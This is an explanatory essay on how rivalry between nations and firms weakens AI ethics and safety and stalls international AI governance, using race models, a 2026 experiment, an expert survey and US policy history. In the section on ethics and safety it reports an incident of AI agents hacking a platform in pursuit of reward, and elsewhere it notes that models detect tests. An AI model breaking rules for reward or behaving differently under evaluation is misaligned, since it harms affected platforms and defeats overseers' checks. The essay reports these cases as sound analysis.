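# How national competition sidelines AI ethics and safety, and how international cooperation on AI governance broke down

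## What the terms mean and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards, pledges and institutions that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to steer how people build and use AI. It is a young field. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019, and a series of international AI summits began in Britain in 2023. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) observes that, over the same years, the major powers have increasingly treated AI as a strategic asset tied to their economic strength and security.

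Many critics argue that when a government or a company treats AI as a contest between nations, it deprives the people who work on AI's harms of staff, time, legal backing and a hearing, and stalls international cooperation on shared risks. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that both countries endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Whether this is evidence against the critics' claim depends on what a declaration can do and on what else could have caused the problems they describe.

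### Ethics and safety

AI ethics concerns fairness, privacy, accountability, labour and human rights in how people build and use AI. A typical case is an automated system that refuses someone a benefit and leaves them no way to contest the decision. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from accidents, misuse or loss of human control of AI systems. A typical case is the 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this incident among the evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

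Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harm that AI already causes, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both fields draw on limited funding and public attention.

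The quarrel became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves working on AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this objection the distraction argument. They pair it with a complaint from the engineering side that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for anyone to build into a system.

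Roytburg and Miller also traced who wrote with whom across 6,442 conference papers, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields are less separate than that figure suggests, since by the study's keyword count about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments on whether alarm about AI's future crowds out concern about its present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran them with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they still worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle how a ministry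 or a laboratory divides a fixed budget, where more money for either ethics or safety may well mean less for the other. Ethics can therefore lose ground to safety even inside an institution that no foreign rival has influenced.

### Models and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or training computation, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. A promise to test "frontier models" may therefore stop covering a system once more capable ones are developed, even though the system is no safer than before.

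An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are available for anyone to download, run and alter. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), "open source" also implies the release of such things as source code, training data and documentation. Open weights matter for governance because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

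An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. Companies run evaluations, and so do AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. (Britain has renamed its own the AI Security Institute.) Release decisions depend partly on the results. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A laboratory that spends as much time on testing as it did two years ago may therefore get less assurance from it.

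### How competition could lower safeguards

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure on both companies and countries. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A country faces a similar choice between advancing its AI industry and adopting safety measures that might slow it, particularly if it believes other countries have no comparable measures. Game theorists have shown formally that such a race can arise even if nobody involved wants weak safeguards.

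A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response. The classic treatment is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis's examples include a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, while a line built only by Russia would give Russia an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither side might build, which Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis.

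States sometimes escape the trap. Jervis models their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side brings little gain, mutual restraint brings large benefits, mutual hostility does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence is easier than attack and each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

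AI looks unpromising on that last count. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are often wrong. Analysts disagree about whether it will favour attackers. Expectations are easier to influence, which is one reason diplomatic meetings matter even when they produce no binding rules. They can give each side some grounds to expect restraint from the other.

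A security dilemma and a race to the bottom often occur together, but each can occur without the other. Two hostile states could build military AI against each other while testing every system strictly, and companies in a single country could remove safeguards even if they had no foreign competitors.

### What forums, standards, pledges and treaties can do

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that carry no legal penalty. Most international AI governance is soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the main international instruments and identifies only one, a treaty, as legally binding.

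A forum is a place where governments meet, such as a summit or the G20 group of large economies. It can produce an agreed text and embarrass governments that refuse to sign, but it cannot force a state or a company to do anything. The OECD principles came out of such a forum and now have 47 adherents. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the principles as a political commitment to make best efforts that is not legally binding.

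A standard specifies how to do something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires them to follow it. A voluntary code can also gain legal weight if following it creates a formal presumption that a company is complying with a legal duty already in force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes voluntary codes in its survey of legal instruments only if they meet this condition. The criterion is sensible because a company that stops following such a code loses the presumption.

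A pledge is a public promise by a company or a government about its own conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines a prominent set of pledges from 2023. In the same year, the G7, a group of seven advanced economies, issued a code of eleven commitments for developers of advanced models. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the code allows each jurisdiction to carry out the commitments in its own way. Breaking a pledge usually leads to bad publicity. Pledges are more useful as evidence than as constraints, because outsiders can compare a dated promise with later behaviour.

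A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it reaches companies through the laws those states then pass. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, needs five ratifications to enter into force. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* reports that it still bound nobody as of March 2026.

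The strongest treaties also include verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes nuclear non-proliferation as its model, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out what states may not do and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors whether they comply. This approach would be hard to apply to AI. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement.

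### Signs of marginalisation and breakdown

Marginalisation means that ethics or safety work loses resources, authority or attention relative to building and deploying AI. Breakdown means that governments stop cooperating or refuse to start. Either would leave evidence that outsiders can look for, though each kind of evidence also has a more innocent explanation.

| Sign | What would count | What else could explain it |
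|---|---|---|
| **Marginalisation** | | |
| Staff | A dissolved team, or departures without replacements | A reorganisation that keeps the same people on the same work |
| Testing time | Fewer days between a finished model and its release | Faster, automated tests |
| Computing power | A smaller share for safety research | Fast growth elsewhere, with no cut in the amount for safety |
| Rules | Repeal, delay or narrower scope | Repair of a badly drafted law |
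| Pledges | Withdrawal or looser wording | A promise that no longer fits the technology |
| Agenda items | A subject missing from meetings that used to cover it | Another body that has taken it over |
| **Breakdown** | | |
| Refusal to sign | A major AI power outside an agreement | An objection to particular wording |
| Withdrawal | Exit from a body, or an end to its funding | A retreat from international bodies in general |
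| Duplicate bodies | Rival institutions with the same task and different members | Ordinary bureaucratic overlap |
| Information not shared | An end to exchanges of test results or incident reports | Trade secrecy, or fear of exposing a security flaw |

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, no longer addresses bias, privacy, environmental impacts or copyright, as the 2025 edition did. This looks like ethics losing its place on an international agenda, although Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement a separate United Nations scientific panel. Their explanation is reasonable, but it holds only as long as someone else covers the omitted topics.

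Fragmentation is the division of AI governance among bodies and blocs with different members, rules and tests. *Brokerage in the Black Box* connects it with rivalry between the United States and China, but also blames the opacity of AI, its rapid spread and the dominant role of private companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that standards and certification schemes overlap and compete for market share. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott counts five US federal agencies that launched overlapping pilot projects on trustworthy AI in a single financial year. Since one government can duplicate its own work this much, two international bodies with similar mandates are weak evidence that cooperation has broken down. Much better evidence would be a state that founds a second body after leaving the first, or that keeps its rivals out.

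### Four possible causes

Even clear evidence that ethics and safety were marginalised, or that cooperation broke down, does not establish the cause. Rivalry between nations is one possible cause. The others are rivalry between companies, lobbying or ideology, and sincere doubt about the risks.

If national rivalry is weakening AI rules, we would expect officials to link a weaker rule to a foreign competitor, and to be more willing to restore it if that competitor accepted the same limit. A mistaken belief that the competitor is racing can weaken rules as much as a correct one. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and colleagues, who report the recommendation, judge that China does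 not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence.

Commercial rivalry would produce a different pattern. Safeguards would weaken when any competitor, domestic or foreign, launched a product, and this would happen in much the same way if only one country had AI companies.

Lobbying is harder to separate from national competition, because lobbyists use the language of national rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all in an essay against AI safety regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". These people may believe what they say, but they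 also stand to gain from lighter rules, so a speech about beating China is poor evidence that China is the reason for a policy change. Better evidence is who asked for the change and whether they wanted it before anyone mentioned a race. Ideology raises the same difficulty, because people who oppose regulation on principle will also find the foreign threat a convenient argument.

A government might also turn down a safety agreement out of honest disagreement, whatever China did. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. They add that international coordination has drawbacks, including slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment. Informed people also disagree about the dangers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent saw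 at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, so a majority did not. A government that shares such doubts ought to change its mind as the evidence changes. But doubts about superintelligence bear mainly on AI safety, and are no reason to drop protections for a person whom an automated system has wrongly refused a benefit.

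## Why rivals cut safety: a model and an experiment

Two developers who both want strong safeguards can still end up with weak ones. The simplest explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, the game Jervis used to model relations between wary states. In this version, each developer either tests a new model thoroughly or cuts testing short to release it early. The table shows the payoffs, with developer A's listed first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

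| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts testing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 5 by cutting tests and 3 by testing thoroughly. If B cuts tests, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by testing. Cutting is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had tested. Neither has misjudged the danger, since the payoffs already include it. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

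A small change to the payoffs turns the game into a stag hunt. If A gets only 2 by cutting while B tests, A would rather test as long as B does, and would cut only if it expected B to cut. The game then has one safe equilibrium and one unsafe one, and the players' expectations determine which they reach. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that Jervis analysed the security dilemma as both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters for diplomacy because convincing reassurance may be enough to keep both sides careful in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a player who is sure the other will be careful still does better by cutting.

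More players usually make the problem worse, a point Dasdan traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. If the harm from one developer's carelessness is fixed and spreads evenly, a careless developer among ten bears about a tenth of it and keeps all of the gain. But players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating, which is one reason verification matters so much in arms control.

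Dasdan argues that AI development is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, provided the payoffs have the order that defines one. Governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons on Dasdan's index of how severe such problems are. The scores are Dasdan's own assessments, so the ranking is more an opinion than a measurement.

### A race between teams

The table allows only two choices, but a developer can also give up a little safety at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for a race to build the first powerful AI.

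In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety lowers a team's performance by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

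A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The size of μ determines how much recklessness affects who wins. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, differences in capability will usually outweigh that, but if μ is 0.1, the most reckless team will nearly always win.

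Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, the task is to find a safety level that no team wants to change from once all have chosen it.

Imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the two are equal:

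se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. As the teams cut safety, a win becomes more likely to end in disaster, so they gain less from cutting further and stop before s reaches zero.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
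| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, if both teams begin at full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team drops to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, even though one in five of its wins is now a disaster. Its rival's payoff falls to 0.32. The rival then has reason to cut too, and the cutting stops only when both are at 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it had at the start.

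Halving enmity restores full safety for two teams, but for five teams enmity would have to fall to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

These remedies can conflict. A government that merges its country's laboratories into one national project reduces the number of teams, but it may increase the enmity between those that remain. If five teams with an enmity of 0.4 become two with an enmity of 1, safety stays at 0.5.

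The teams in the model can be companies as well as countries. A company that expects to go bankrupt if a competitor wins may have just as much enmity as a government that fears foreign domination. The model therefore explains how rivalry can reduce safety, but not whether national or commercial rivalry did so in any particular case.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about one another might not make teams behave more safely.

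If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the greater risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the safety level depends on the leader's margin, Δ, over the team in second place. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, which is not worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety at 0.3 without being overtaken, but one that is 0.05 ahead can set it no higher than 0.05. Two teams that know they are almost level will therefore take hardly any precautions.

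The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether it is safer for teams to know both capabilities or only their own depends on the other numbers. When capability matters a great deal, knowing both is more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close.

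In the model, the argument against openness between rival states applies to information about how capable the teams are. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was still testing its systems would instead be sharing information about safeguards, which could help both sides keep to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capability can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

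### Luck, laggards and safer technology

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let chance affect who wins. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 20. When decisiveness is infinite, the leader always wins, and two uninformed states choose the same safety level as in the earlier model.

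Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage is worth more. They also qualify the earlier warning that information can make a race more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, public information, which lets both states know where they stand, is more dangerous than private information in highly decisive races and safer in other races.

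The race for the atomic bomb shows the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the project went ahead partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

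People disagree about how decisive an AI race would be. Vladimir Putin has said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Governments that believed those analysts would have less reason to cut safety and less to fear from disclosing their progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects overall safety. Safety is then a public good. It benefits both states no matter which one provides it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other.

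In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little capability, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

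This complicates any policy of holding a rival back, such as restricting its supply of advanced chips. A large lead may discourage the rival from racing at all, but a modest lead over a hostile and capable rival may provoke the recklessness the leader fears.

Stafford and colleagues also show that what they call risk compensation can reduce the benefit of safety research and, in some cases, increase the overall danger. When a technology is so dangerous that neither state is using it, making it somewhat safer may lead one of them to deploy it.

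### The 2026 experiment

These models describe what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what people did when they played such a race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants were about 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent came from South Africa. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

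Each participant played the part of a company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Participant chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

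A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner, but not a loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

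In a single round, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma. Only the possible setback at the end can make mutual safety better for both.

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe an average of 64 per cent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants were not. Participants' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played the race.

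The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that took account of nationality, age and sex. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, so the two groups differed in more than the level of risk.

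Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions, so they searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later, though this link was weaker.

The evidence is weaker for the idea behind the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of extra lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant, and it becomes smaller and not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fear of falling behind may well be real, but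 the experiment more strongly supports a simpler finding, that people tend to answer unsafe play with unsafe play.

### Four strategies and the limits of the game

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a simulation to see which ways of playing would succeed. It contains four strategies:

- **Always Safe** chooses Safe in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** chooses Unsafe in every round.
- **Conditionally Safe** opens with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
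- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

Simulated players tend to imitate whoever earns more, and occasionally switch strategies at random. When they strongly favour imitating higher earners, Always Unsafe takes over at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent. Always Safe does not survive at any of these levels. Its opponent can play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step with almost no risk.

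The simulation matched the real participants best when higher earnings had only a weak influence on which strategy simulated players adopted, and random switching was common. Fernández Domingos and Han compared the simulation with the median rate of Unsafe choices in each group, not with individual players' choices. The four strategies therefore plausibly describe the overall pattern, but the comparison does not show how many people used each one.

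Conditionally Safe also owes its success at 90 per cent to an unusual rule that spares the loser of the race from the setback. Against an Unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind and loses. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms everybody. The dangers that worry governments most, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, would harm the losers too.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this focus on private risk and several other limits. Their races were short and had only two players, with none of the regulation, reputation or uncertainty about capabilities that shape real ones. The experiment also had no group who played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. People might have chosen Unsafe anyway because it paid more.

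The experiment's conditions are even further from those that states face. Its participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, under rules that guaranteed Unsafe development would be faster. A government decides through ministries, advisers and legislatures, often over several years, and it may not know whether dropping a safeguard would speed anything up. The experiment shows that people can end up playing unsafely without any special taste for risk, but historical evidence is needed to establish whether governments have done the same.

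### When a rule would help

Han and other co-authors have studied for several years how regulation might change such races. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of that work, regulation, incentives and differences between competitors can all change how common unsafe behaviour is. The title of a 2022 paper presents voluntary safety commitments as an escape from over-regulation.

The payoffs in the experiment help to show why no single remedy suits every case. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated what would happen if each player had to commit to being Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. The result depends on the maximum risk of a setback:

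| Maximum risk | Stable outcome | What could make the players better off |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 13% | Both Unsafe, and both prefer it | Nothing, since they already have the better outcome |
| About 13% to 51% | Both Unsafe, though both would prefer Safe | A rule that someone enforces |
| About 51% to 92% | Either both Safe or both Unsafe | An agreement that each expects the other to keep |
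| Above about 92% | Both Safe | Nothing, since caution is already in their interest |

The second row has the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, and the third has the logic of a stag hunt. Voluntary pledges and summit declarations have the best chance of working in the third row, because neither player gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps. In the second row, each player would do better by breaking a pledge, so a pledge without enforcement would probably fail.

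The table includes only the players' own losses. If a setback also harmed people outside the race, the case for a rule would be stronger in every row, including the first. Developers might then accept risks that the public would reject.

### How experts rate the danger

A survey of specialists suggests that many see AI in this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

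One of the 24 risks in the study was competitive dynamics, in which developers or "state-like actors" race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated its severity at 3.49 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

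When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent. This may mean that experts think precautions would work unusually well against all three dangers. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high initial ratings had further to fall, and that each expert may have had different precautions in mind.

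One participant thought industry could slow the race with fairly little coordination, for instance through a jointly owned insurance company whose members would police one another, but was less certain about the international level. Another pointed out that a race can weaken the institutions meant to restrain it, as developers lobby for deregulation and political shifts change what a government's testing body works on.

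There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Han, who co-authored the experiment, is also one of the study's many authors, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

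The study also groups companies and states together. Its ratings show that many specialists take racing seriously as a cause of harm, but not how much of the danger comes from rivalry between nations rather than between firms.

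## How governments relaxed safety rules to compete

American presidents give written reasons for their orders, so it is easier to trace how fear of falling behind led to changed rules in the United States. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, he required companies that trained the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order did not require a licence or give any official the power to stop a release. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* notes that it also dealt with civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination. The essay still criticises governments for increasingly focusing on hypothetical future systems while AI was already harming people.

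Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American "global AI dominance" national policy and told agencies to undo any measures under Biden's order that conflicted with it. The government gave up its legal claim to see developers' test results. The practical loss is harder to measure, because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but never completed it, and companies could still test their models and share the results voluntarily.

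In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which gave more support to AI safety than to AI ethics. It placed no new safety duties on developers, but it backed research into understanding and controlling AI systems and called for tests of whether frontier models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. On ethics, it recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

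### The attempts to override state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so states wrote their own. A 2025 California law requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A 2024 Colorado law addressed discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order instead, describing the country as in a race with adversaries. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remained in force unless a court or Congress overturned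 them.

In 2026 members of Congress began to propose federal duties for AI developers in exchange for overriding state AI laws. A June House draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording seems to leave states some room to regulate how an employer or a bank uses AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

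By September, senators were discussing a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The draft would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could contest the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

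### Executive Order 14409

While Congress negotiated, Trump had already created a voluntary system by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, presents the order as building on the December order about state laws.

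Under the order, officials design a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is partly meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

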